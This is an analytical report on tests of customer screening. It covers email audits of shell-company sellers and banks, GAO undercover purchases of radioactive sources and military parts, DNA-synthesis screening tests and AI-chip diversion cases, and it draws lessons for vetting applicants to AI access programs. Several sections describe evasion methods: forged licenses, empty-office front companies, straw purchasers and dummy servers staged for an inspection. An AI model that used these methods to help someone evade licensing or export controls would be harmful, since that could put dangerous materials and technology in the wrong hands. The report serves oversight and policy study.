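Firms were as likely to offer an anonymous company to a customer who looked corrupt as to a harmless one. Only the terrorism profile clearly reduced such offers. But firms answered both risky profiles less often. Counting offers on any terms, the harmless placebo profile received one 44% of the time, the corruption profile 38% and the terrorism profile 32%. By the pass-rate rule, this first step would somewhat reduce the share of customers with risky profiles.

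Reminding firms of the rule had almost no effect, so ignorance of it probably did not explain their noncompliance. Mentioning FATF penalties had no significant effect either. But in the American experiment, naming the Internal Revenue Service as the enforcer cut offers without ID from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%.

With an offer of extra money, requests for certified ID fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, which Findley and colleagues took as a sign that money makes firms less strict. But firms' offers to proceed without any ID also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, although chance could explain that drop. Some firms apparently accepted weaker documents while others became more cautious.

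### What to divide by

In the study's best-known results, 48% of replies didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. Both figures exclude firms that didn't reply, and the 48% includes firms that asked for a passport copy but didn't require it to be certified. Findley, Gullo and colleagues later tallied 7,146 emails from this study in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022) and counted 616 offers that didn't require ID. That is about 9% of all emails, 22% of replies, and 30% of replies from firms willing to do business.

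Comparisons between countries depend on whether the rate is calculated from all emails or only from replies. American firms offered an anonymous company in response to 9.2% of emails, against 8.4% in the international sample, which makes them look almost average. But only 23% of them replied, and of those that did, 41.5% wanted no ID, against 16.5% internationally. The first comparison matters to someone shopping for a company, because emailing more firms takes little effort, while a regulator who wants to know whether active firms follow the rules should care more about the second.

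Silence is a problem for this second measure only if some firms ignored emails because the customer seemed risky. To find out, the researchers wrote again to firms that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90% ignored this email too, and the researchers concluded that risk had little to do with the silence. However, this check selects the firms least likely to answer anyone. Because profiles were randomly assigned, comparing their non-response rates gives a better estimate. Firms ignored the terrorism profile 58% of the time and the placebo 45% of the time, which suggests that nearly a quarter of the non-responses to the terrorism profile were refusals. For the corruption profile, the figure is about a sixth.

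*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015), the journal version of the study, described it as alarming that the corruption profile lowered compliance. Requests for certified ID fell from 18.9% to 15.2% of emails, but as a share of replies they hardly changed, from 34% to 33%. For the terrorism profile, the share of replies rose to 37%. Firms that answer a suspicious email may differ from firms that answer a harmless one, so these shares are not a clean experimental comparison. Still, they suggest that most of the fall came from firms not replying, and that the firms that did reply asked for certified ID about as often as usual.

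### Stricter tax havens

Findley and colleagues found that it was harder to get an offer of an anonymous company in tax havens than elsewhere, although politicians and campaigners had long blamed the havens for such companies. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in a tax haven to get one offer without ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in the rich countries of the OECD (around 10 in a later summary by the same researchers). No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In the American experiment, only 10 of the 1,722 firms asked for certified ID.

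Since poorer countries did better than rich ones, the cost of checking can't be the main obstacle. Supervision is a more likely explanation. Several governments that license formation firms and inspect their records had nearly perfect results, while the United States did not regulate these firms at all. Larger countries had also spent years pressing the tax havens to tighten their laws. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reported the same ranking from 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms, but it was part of the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also found that firms in tax havens, unlike firms elsewhere, responded to reminders about international rules.

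### Real companies and real banks

Banks are larger than formation firms, and regulators watch them more closely. Lying to a bank in writing can also be a crime, so the next study had to avoid false statements. For *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) set up real companies in places with different reputations, and research assistants emailed banks under their own names to ask for an account. Australia and New Zealand served as the placebo. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax evasion, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh corruption, and Pakistan terrorism. The business's stated revenue also varied, from $500,000 to $30 million, and half of the emails contained extra text, such as a statement that the owner would not reveal his identity.

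About 5,000 banks received 15,563 emails and answered 22.7% of them. The link to Pakistan and the owner's insistence on secrecy clearly made banks refuse more often, but there is little sign that either made them ask for more evidence. The other countries of registration made banks somewhat less likely to reply but otherwise made little difference, and the stated revenue made none. Before the results came in, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict them, and the scholars expected far larger effects. The researchers also wrote to about 7,000 company formation firms and other intermediaries, which reacted to risk even less than the banks did.

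Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) wrote in their summary of *Banking bad?* that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies, but in the abstract to the study's *Replication Data* they call banks moderately responsive to risk, with small effects. The second description fits better with the reactions to Pakistan and to secrecy. To explain the results, they suggest that large organizations handle new customers by routine. An employee can follow a checklist to ask everybody for a passport, but must use judgment to decide how suspicious to be of a particular company.

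The honesty requirement also weakened the warning signs. A consultancy with genuine research income is not obviously suspect just because it is registered in Bangladesh. A bank could reasonably treat it like one from New Zealand, though it would have less excuse for overlooking the owner's refusal to be named.

About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents didn't specify that these had to belong to the company's real owner. The assistants who wrote the emails represented the companies but didn't own them, so a bank could have examined a genuine passport without learning who controlled the company. Company-formation firms routinely sell the services of nominees, people who hold a company post on paper for somebody else. An access program can't find out who controls a company by checking a nominee's face and passport more thoroughly.

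### A decade of new rules

Governments tightened the rules on company ownership considerably after the first study. In 2020 and 2021 Findley and colleagues repeated it with about 5,400 emails, drawing on a larger pool of firms. They found that offers without ID rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, while requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

They tentatively concluded that the new rules had brought no improvement and that matters may have become worse. The two pools of firms differ, because the second search was more thorough and some of the original firms had closed, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little. Firms refused 37% of the customers they answered, up from 27%, which could be a sign of some improvement. Some firms may have decided that taking on foreign strangers was no longer worth the trouble, which would keep out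 some criminals, along with honest customers who write from abroad. Among the firms still willing to sell, however, the share that insisted on certified ID fell from about a third to less than a quarter.

These results could not reflect the main reform of the decade, public registers of company owners, because the researchers counted requests for documents. An owner could typically make an entry in a register without supplying documents. In the British register, for example, someone had entered a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

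### Sanctioned Russians before and after the invasion

A sanctions list should be the easiest warning sign to act on, because the names are public and the penalties can include prison. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) sent more than 10,000 emails to a pool of 6,068 law firms, accountants and formation firms, asking for shell companies or help with bank accounts. Some emails used the names of six sanctioned Russian officials, with only the middle initial changed. An online search for any of these names immediately turned up the sanctions. The officials were listed under Magnitsky laws, which the United States first passed in 2012 and which forbid firms to deal with the people named. The neutral customers used for comparison were from Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

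The first round ran from November 2019 to December 2020, and the second took place in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Here a firm counted as compliant if it asked for photo ID from the real owner or for a meeting in person.

| Country and period | Customer | Emails | No reply | Refused | Asked to identify the owner | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
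| Magnitsky law, before | Neutral | 3,552 | 75.6% | 13.0% | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| | Sanctioned | 236 | 77.5% | 13.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Magnitsky law, after | Neutral | 555 | 68.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| | Sanctioned | 579 | 84.5% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| No such law, before | Neutral | 4,684 | 62.8% | 16.6% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| | Sanctioned | 333 | 64.0% | 15.9% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| No such law, after | Neutral | 322 | 63.0% | 17.4% | 12.4% | 6.8% |
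| | Sanctioned | 340 | 77.4% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 5.3% |

Before the invasion, firms in countries with a Magnitsky law treated a sanctioned official almost the same as a stranger from New Zealand. This round included only 236 emails from sanctioned names, so it could have missed even a halving of anonymous offers. It was large enough to rule out a jump in unanswered emails like the one in 2022, when 14.6% of emails from neutral customers led to an offer on any terms, compared with 6.9% of those from sanctioned customers. Even in 2022, 19 of the 579 emails from sanctioned names led to an offer with no check on the owner.

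The law had not changed between the rounds, and firms in countries without such a law reacted in much the same way. Findley and colleagues concluded that the war accounted for most of the difference and that the law strengthened the effect. By their estimates, the law's contribution looks small. The additional non-response to sanctioned names after the invasion was 14.4 percentage points in countries with a Magnitsky law and 13.2 points in the others.

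The experiment also included no Russian customers who were not under sanctions, so its results cannot distinguish firms that looked up the customer's name from firms that had stopped answering Russians. Refusing to answer Russians shuts out every honest one and does nothing to stop a sanctioned official who applies through someone with a British name.

### What an email can and cannot test

In all these studies, the researchers gave their customers an obviously suspicious nationality, line of work or name to see whether firms would react. A firm that misses such signs will probably miss subtler ones, so the failures are also evidence of how firms would handle careful adversaries. Refusals are much weaker evidence, because a firm that turns away a man who says he works for a Saudi charity and wants secrecy might still accept a front company with a dull business, a tidy website and a director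 from Norway.

A well-resourced adversary would try to look like the placebo customers, so their pass rate of 44%, or 8.7% without any ID, is the closest estimate of the adversary's pass rate in these experiments. The estimate is rough because the placebo customers also asked for secrecy and lower taxes, which may have put off firms that would have welcomed a plainer request. An opportunist is less skilled at hiding signs of risk and so is closer to the risky profiles.

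The terrorism profile, which consisted of a nationality, a place of work and a connection with Muslim charities, was the only one that clearly reduced anonymous offers in the first study. Nearly everyone who fits that description is honest. Screening on such features lowers the pass rate of constrained legitimate users, while an adversary with money can use an applicant from another country.

An email reply also doesn't show how a firm would handle an actual sale. The researchers bought nothing in *Global Shell Games*, partly because signing legal papers in an invented name would have been an offense. A firm that asks for no documents in its first message might ask for them before taking payment. The study could also overstate compliance, because it counted a request for a certified passport as compliant without testing whether the firm would notice a forgery or a stand-in. The few completed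 purchases are consistent with the email results. According to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016), an NPR journalist bought one company in Belize and one in Delaware in 2012. The Belize firm checked the journalist's identity and the Delaware firm did not.

### What registration papers prove

Anthropic asks organizations for registration details, which show that a company exists but not that anyone has verified its owner. That verification depends on the firm that sold the company, and the buyer chooses the firm. An access program that accepts registrations from everywhere therefore relies on the least careful seller, even if most sellers are careful.

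The price fails the separation condition too, since a few thousand dollars will deter a freelance researcher sooner than a state. The burden also varies by country in ways unrelated to honesty. Findley and colleagues had still not finished registering their company in Pakistan more than two years after starting. A local founder might have an easier time than they did as foreigners, but requiring a registered company clearly burdens some honest applicants far more than others.

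The programs also ask for evidence that a business is active, such as a contract, a client reference or a record of reported software flaws. These experiments didn't test such evidence, so their results don't apply to it.

A reviewer could give more weight to company documents from places where sellers do check customers' identities, such as Jersey or the Cayman Islands. Official assessments are little help in finding such places. Allred and colleagues compared the FATF's grades for each country with what formation firms there did. Grades on two of the three relevant standards predicted almost nothing, and the grade for ownership transparency explained less than 4% of the variation. In a comparison by Findley and colleagues, a more detailed index of each jurisdiction's laws explained more, but still only 17%.

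## Undercover attempts to buy dangerous materials

The political scientists who emailed company-formation firms didn't buy anything. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, went further in tests published in 2007, 2016 and 2022. They invented companies, obtained or forged licenses for radioactive material, and approached sellers. The regulator had changed its procedures in response to earlier criticism before each test, so the three tests are a repeated trial of one screening system.

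Radioactive material has many ordinary uses, such as treating cancer and finding flaws in welds. GAO was concerned about dirty bombs, which use conventional explosives to spread radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks quantities of the material in five categories, and the first three are dangerous. A category 3 quantity can permanently injure somebody who handles it for some hours, and category 2 starts at ten times the minimum for category 3.

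The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses users in some states. In the others, known as agreement states, the state government issues the licenses under an agreement with the NRC. The NRC (2026) counts 40 agreement states and roughly 22,700 licenses in all. A buyer faces two checks, because the regulator decides whether to grant a license and the seller decides whether to trust it.

### A company without an office

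In the first test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators incorporated two companies near Washington, neither of which had an office. One was in an agreement state, which grants its own licenses, and the other was in a state where the NRC grants them. In February 2007 the investigators mailed almost identical license applications, naming one investigator as company president and another as radiation safety officer.

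The NRC had recently given its examiners 12 ways to verify that a new applicant would use the material as stated. These included searching for the company online and asking the state whether it was registered, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them. The NRC's examiner phoned after nine days to ask for corrections, including a promise to return the machines to the company's office between construction jobs. The investigators promised this in writing, and the license arrived about four weeks after they had applied. The examiner had confirmed that the applicant could complete the form and agree to safe procedures, but had not verified that it had an office. GAO thought that a few web searches or phone calls would have raised serious doubts.

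The license covered only small quantities. The investigators altered it to remove the limit and sent it to two suppliers, who both quoted prices and agreed to ship. One offered a volume discount. A representative of one supplier said his company looked for the license's front page and compared the order with the limit shown there, but didn't check the terms with the NRC. GAO didn't complete the purchases, but the machines would together have contained a category 3 quantity.

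In the agreement state, the examiner phoned after ten days and said she would visit the office and storage facilities before granting a license. The investigators withdrew the application. The state had long required such visits, while the NRC's guidance only listed them as an option.

When GAO revealed the test in June 2007, the NRC suspended its licensing program. Within two weeks, it issued new criteria for deciding when an applicant needed a visit or an in-person meeting.

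### Three empty offices

By the second test, the NRC was telling its regional offices and the agreement states to visit every applicant they didn't already know and ask about the business, the facility, radiation safety and staff qualifications. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators invented three companies, leased vacant space for each, and applied to two agreement states and one NRC office. They asked for a source just below the category 2 threshold and did nothing to make the space look like a working business.

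Two applications failed because officials asked hard questions during the visit. The third official accepted the investigators' assurances without looking into key aspects of the company, and the state granted the license. Duncan White, a health physicist at the NRC, blamed the approval on licensing staff who hadn't completed all the required steps. The officials who refused the other two companies had followed every step. This suggests the procedure could catch a crude front company when staff followed it. But an adversary who can apply in several states can get a license if just one office is careless.

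Sellers were no harder to convince than in 2007. The investigators used the genuine license and an altered copy with two vendors, who agreed to sell them amounts that together reached a category 2 quantity, about twice what the license allowed.

After GAO disclosed the test, the state revoked the license, and the NRC warned manufacturers and distributors. The NRC and all the agreement states had retrained their licensing staff by December 2015. In 2019 the NRC tightened its guidance again by clarifying who counts as an unknown applicant, requiring the visit to be in person, and adding questions about the applicant's ability to keep the material secure. GAO eventually accepted that this sufficiently addressed its concerns about visits, but its recommendation that sellers confirm licenses with the regulator remained open.

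### Forged licenses

In the third test, GAO bypassed the licensing office. Starting in 2020, it set up five shell companies in four agreement states and gave them websites, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO rented no premises and presented sellers with forged licenses.

A seller of category 1 or 2 material must confirm the buyer's license with the regulator or through an online verification system. For category 3, the seller can choose among several methods, including just obtaining a copy of the license. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American vendors obtained copies, sent invoices, took payment and shipped category 3 material. The investigators refused the packages on delivery, so the material stayed under the control of the vendor or shipper.

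A third order, placed with a foreign vendor, failed because the vendor checked the license with the agreement state. No US rule required this check, and it could only have lost the vendor a sale. The state recognized the license as false and alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO. The American vendors could have made the same check, which would probably have exposed the forgeries they were shown.

The NRC reminded its licensees of the existing rules. It agreed that sellers should eventually confirm category 3 licenses but declined to order them to do so immediately. It also argued that GAO had considered the possible consequences of an attack but not how likely one was or what other protections existed.

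The two agencies also count harm differently. GAO had estimated that a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity could cause hundreds of deaths from evacuations and billions of dollars in damage. When the NRC sets security requirements, it considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with much larger quantities. GAO cited a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, where about one curie of cesium-137, less than half a category 3 quantity, caused $156 million in cleanup and other costs.

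### Documents, visits and calls to the issuer

The table counts how often each kind of check let GAO's companies through.

| Check | Times GAO faced it | Passed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator reviews documents only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller reviews a license only | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Regulator visits, or announces a visit | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Seller confirms the license with its issuer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

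These samples are tiny. If the three companies that officials visited for the 2016 report had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. The evidence on documents is somewhat firmer, since seven passes in seven attempts would suggest a pass rate of at least 59%. But GAO didn't choose its states and sellers at random, and it kept some details of the 2022 investigation secret.

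The reasons for the failures are more informative than the rates. An examiner who has only an application can check only whether it is complete and consistent, and a competent impostor can submit one that is. A site visit lets the examiner compare the application with the actual premises. It also comes close to satisfying the separation condition, at least against adversaries with little money. An honest user of radioactive gauges already has an office and a place to store them, so a visit costs the business little, while an impostor has to rent and equip premises. In 2007 the investigators gave up at the prospect of doing so.

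GAO's investigators were skilled but spent little. They knew how to investigate fraud, one took a course in radiation safety, and none risked prison, so an opportunist would probably do worse. As in the email experiments, the refusals are weaker evidence than the successes, because a well-resourced adversary could do everything GAO did and also pay for furniture, equipment and a qualified employee to meet the inspector.

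How well a call to the issuer works depends less on the adversary's budget, because a better forgery doesn't change the regulator's records. But a call can't expose a license that the regulator granted by mistake. In 2007 and 2016, GAO's invented companies held genuine licenses. A call would have revealed the real limit on quantity, but it would also have confirmed that the company was a licensed user. Sellers who rely on the issuer therefore still depend on the quality of its visits. Confirming a license also doesn't show how much a buyer already owns, because the national tracking system leaves out category 3 sources.

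An AI access program would learn less from a site visit, because a genuine software security firm may be three people with laptops, and an adversary can reproduce that cheaply.

GAO sent no honest applicants, so its tests can't show how many small businesses the same checks turn away, or whether impostors pass more often than those businesses do. The tests show only that some adversaries get through, which is not enough to establish adverse selection.

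### A rule that ended in a tie

The NRC's commissioners have twice split evenly over stricter controls on category 3 material. In 2009 a two-to-two vote blocked a proposal to include it in the tracking system. In December 2021 the Commission told its staff to write a rule requiring sellers to confirm category 3 licenses, and the staff submitted a draft a year later.

The draft rule would have required sellers to verify a buyer's license through the online system or with the issuer. In an emergency, a seller could have accepted the buyer's word but would have had to confirm the license by the end of the next business day. Applicants would have had to show that they would use the material as stated, for example by setting up facilities or installing safety equipment. In *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability Rulemaking*, Commissioner Crowell voted to publish the draft for comment and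 said that it dealt appropriately with the weaknesses GAO had found. The Commission again tied two to two in March 2024, and the NRC formally abandoned the rule on April 2 (Federal Register, 2024).

By March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on the requirement, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. Almost 19 years after the first test, a seller could still ship category 3 material relying on a copied license. The NRC had also postponed work on features that would make licenses harder to forge, and now expects to finish that work in early 2027. In June, GAO told the NRC's chairman in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the agency had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. GAO has also suggested that Congress consider directing the NRC to update its security measures for category 3.

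The NRC's 2026 proposals mostly aim to reduce the burden on users. One of them, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), published in April, would loosen several security requirements for the most dangerous sources but wouldn't change how sellers verify licenses. Employees with unescorted access to these sources would no longer be reinvestigated every ten years. The NRC says that no reinvestigation has led an employer to withdraw access since the requirement took effect in 2013. That could be because these employees stay trustworthy or because the reviews are poor at finding those who don't.

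A May proposal would let users of portable gauges and some other low-risk equipment register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the rules, without applying for an individual license. The NRC argues that individual applications are an unnecessary burden because most licenses for portable gauges are nearly identical. The proposal would keep inspections equivalent to current ones and bar registrants from accumulating a category 2 quantity. But it would also remove the individual application, the step that led a state examiner to arrange a visit in 2007. The abandoned draft would have done the opposite for devices containing a category 3 quantity, limiting future transfers to buyers with individual licenses on the grounds that a seller has no practical way to verify a license that the regulator never issued to a particular user. The executive order behind the 2026 proposals set a November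 23 deadline for final rules.

### Military goods for a front company

In 2009, American law didn't require sellers of many sensitive goods to check domestic buyers. The government restricted exports of night-vision equipment and missile components, for example, but a company could sell them within the United States without investigating the customer. The company risked liability only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer represented a foreign government or planned to export the goods.

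In *Military and Dual-Use Technology*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how GAO investigators tried to buy 12 kinds of military and dual-use equipment through a front company with a website, rented mailboxes and invented staff. They bought ten for about $14,300, including a switch that can help detonate a nuclear weapon ($735), a chip that can guide missiles ($3,146) and an engine-monitoring computer for the F-16 fighter ($570). A distributor lent them the eleventh, secure military radios, and offered one investigator a job. The seller of the twelfth, an electronic measuring instrument, confirmed that no verification was needed, but the investigators decided not to buy it because of its price.

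In five of the ten purchases, the seller asked the buyer to state in writing how it would use the goods or whether it would export them. None of these sellers recognized the statement as false. The seller of the F-16 computer did the most checking, but its public-records check on the invented buyer found nothing suspicious. A body-armor seller noticed that the billing and delivery addresses differed and called the credit card company, which could confirm that the card was valid but not who was buying the armor.

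Two sellers had voluntary policies of checking military identification, but one never asked for it and the other accepted a fake ID. A night-vision distributor sold only to the military and police, but it approved the front company as a dealer, which gave the company access to the same equipment. The restriction depended on how well the distributor vetted its dealers, and an AI program that lets members serve outside clients faces a similar risk.

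GAO also mailed harmless dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology, and US officials didn't inspect the packages. Enforcement officials said they couldn't search everything leaving the country. So the domestic sale was often the last good opportunity to stop an illegal export.

Real smugglers had already exploited the same weakness. In 2005 a court sentenced a man to three years in prison for his part in exporting nuclear-capable switches to Pakistan. The buyers had claimed that the switches were for medical use.

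The sellers in this test hadn't broken any rule, so the results show how voluntary checks performed. A legal duty might have made the sellers more careful, but the later sales of radioactive material give some reason to doubt that. Those vendors were required to verify licenses, and the two American ones complied using the least demanding method the rules allowed.

### Synthetic DNA

Researchers order custom DNA from companies that make it from a sequence they supply. Most orders are harmless, but some sequences could help someone recreate a dangerous virus. The U.S. Government's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) therefore recommended that companies screen the sequence and the customer, and follow up where necessary. Compliance was voluntary. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group, notes that members of the industry's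 main screening body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have screened orders since 2009.

The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's production capacity. But *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by a research group called the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, says nobody knows how much commercial DNA goes unscreened.

In the best-known test, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus under FBI oversight. An opinion article in the DC Journal reports that 36 of 38 companies shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members.

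This result is weaker evidence about customer checks than the headline figure suggests. The students disguised the orders, so a company that failed to recognize the sequence had little reason to look more closely at the customer. The 36 shipments therefore can't be divided between failures to recognize the DNA and failures to question the buyer. Accepting an invented researcher is a mistake about identity, but accepting a real researcher at a real institution is not, even if the company misses something in the order. The figure shouldn't be read as a 95% pass rate for front companies.

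The test is relevant to what DNA sellers ask customers to prove. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT professor, has warned that screening could fail if consortium members ship hazardous fragments without proof of biosafety approval, which shows that an institution has reviewed the work's safety. Such proof addresses what the customer is allowed to do, which a passport or company registration doesn't. A seller could confirm the approval with the institution, much as the foreign vendor confirmed GAO's license with the state. Sellers have reason to hesitate, because checks that need human judgment become relatively more expensive as order volume grows.

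*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that screening could meaningfully reduce risk if roughly 80% of providers did it. This depends on attackers not knowing which providers screen, so they can't choose one that doesn't. IFP thinks two decades of voluntary measures haven't achieved the necessary coverage or effectiveness. The consortium's 80% share of capacity doesn't meet that standard by itself, because it measures production rather than the share of providers, and nearly all the members in the MIT test shipped the fragments.

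American policy has been moving away from purely voluntary screening. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy from providers that attest to screening their orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcing screening requirements, including customer verification, rather than relying on voluntary attestation.

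EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes tests planned for 2024 and 2025 that would vary both the customer's attributes and the riskiness of the sequence. Ordering the same sequence under different customer profiles would isolate the effect of the customer check. Including ordinary small laboratories among those profiles would also measure how often the check turns away honest buyers.

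## Front companies in chip smuggling and sanctions evasion

Real front companies buy goods for someone else, unlike the companies GAO invented. Prosecutors have recently described several that bought AI chips for customers in China. These buyers had far more money than GAO's investigators, and some of the sellers were large companies with compliance staff.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Most of these chips are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies such as Dell and Supermicro build into servers. Chinese demand continued, so anyone who could buy the chips elsewhere and bring them into China had something valuable to sell.

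### How diversion works

Diversion begins with a buyer whom the seller has no obvious reason to refuse, such as a registered company in Texas or Singapore. The buyer lies about the end use, typically claiming that it will run the servers itself or lease them to its customers. The goods then go to a third country where they can be shipped without a license, and somebody there forwards them to the hidden recipient. Along the way, people may relabel or repack the goods so that they no longer match the original order.

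Each party on this route has only part of the evidence. The seller knows who placed the order and what they said about its use, the shipper has an address, and a customs officer has a declaration to compare with the export rules. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the labels gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries did not require a license at the time, and the alleged lie concerned what would happen after the goods arrived. The paperwork therefore appeared valid, and an officer who followed every rule would have let the goods leave the United States.

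### A real estate firm in Florida

Two of the four people accused of illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China used their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy them, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The company never took part in a real estate transaction. Prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing the newer H100 chips and one of 50 H200 chips. The group allegedly shipped through Malaysia and Thailand, and $3.89 million in wire transfers from China paid for the scheme.

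A seller who looked up the buyer might have wondered why a realtor wanted chips for data centers, but the alleged supplier, Brian Raymond, is one of the accused. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's GPUs. If the charges are true, the person best placed to check the customer was profiting from the sale and already knew why the realtor wanted the chips. The fake contracts and false paperwork that prosecutors describe would then have served to mislead the authorities and perhaps suppliers further up the chain. The department's announcement doesn't describe any check by those suppliers, or what first alerted investigators.

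### Operation Gatekeeper

The facts are firmer in Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation, because Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips over about eight months. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. A bank might have noticed these transfers, but a seller dealing with Hao Global could have seen only an American customer paying its bills.

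Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. The complaint against Gong alleges that the group obtained chips through intermediaries and straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. Sellers were allegedly told that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that didn't exist, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

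Like a nominee, a straw purchaser can pass an identity check with genuine documents. Only a check on where the goods went afterward could expose the arrangement, and the department doesn't report that the sellers made one. It also doesn't explain how the investigation began. At some point federal officers detained a shipment, and Yuan allegedly helped prepare a story to get it released. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash in the whole investigation.

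### A warehouse of dummy servers

In the largest case, the seller checked more than once. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, along with Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Willy Sun, a contractor. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. The orders totaled about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say servers worth about $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to Converge Digest.

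Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. Fortune (2026) reports that the accused allegedly had thousands of replicas put in a warehouse and arranged for a team to set them up, including the team's meals. A recording allegedly captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers in December, just before a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors also say that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

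Site visits worked fairly well against GAO's invented companies, which had empty premises or none. The Supermicro allegations involve an adversary that could afford to fill its premises. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers can confirm that the right number of server-like objects is present, but not that they work. To check that, the inspectors would have had to switch the machines on and run something.

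A board member of Supermicro, the seller, also allegedly helped the scheme by bringing in the customer. Supermicro's compliance team would have been checking that customer, and a commentator told Fortune (2026) that the team had apparently failed to detect an entire fake company. According to KEYT, prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it has a robust compliance program and is cooperating.

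### What suppliers heard in Singapore

The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three officers of the Aperia Group lied to their server suppliers, Dell, Supermicro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that one of the group's companies would be the end user. A fourth man, Li Ming, who police say controlled a company named Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee there and that the company would keep its servers and lease them to others.

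The suppliers therefore had an answer on file about who would use the machines, and the police statement mentions no further check. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the case involved an estimated US$390 million. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), in November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth man, who was both a director of one company and an executive of another that had purportedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions.

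Accounts differ on how the case began. Singapore's home affairs minister said in 2025 that it started with an anonymous tip that hadn't come from any government. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) traces it to an American investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties. Supplier checks didn't expose the buyers in either account.

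The servers went to Malaysia and perhaps further. Prosecutors may not need to prove where they ended up, because the main charges concern false statements to suppliers. That makes the case easier to bring, but even convictions might leave the final recipient unknown. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal has since linked Li to a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers.

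### Pleas, charges and suspicions

Hsu and Sun have pleaded guilty. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun admitted four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to break export controls and to defraud the United States. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. The Singapore courts have yet to decide the charges against five people and six companies. In December 2026, EconoTimes still described the claims about Janford Realtor as allegations.

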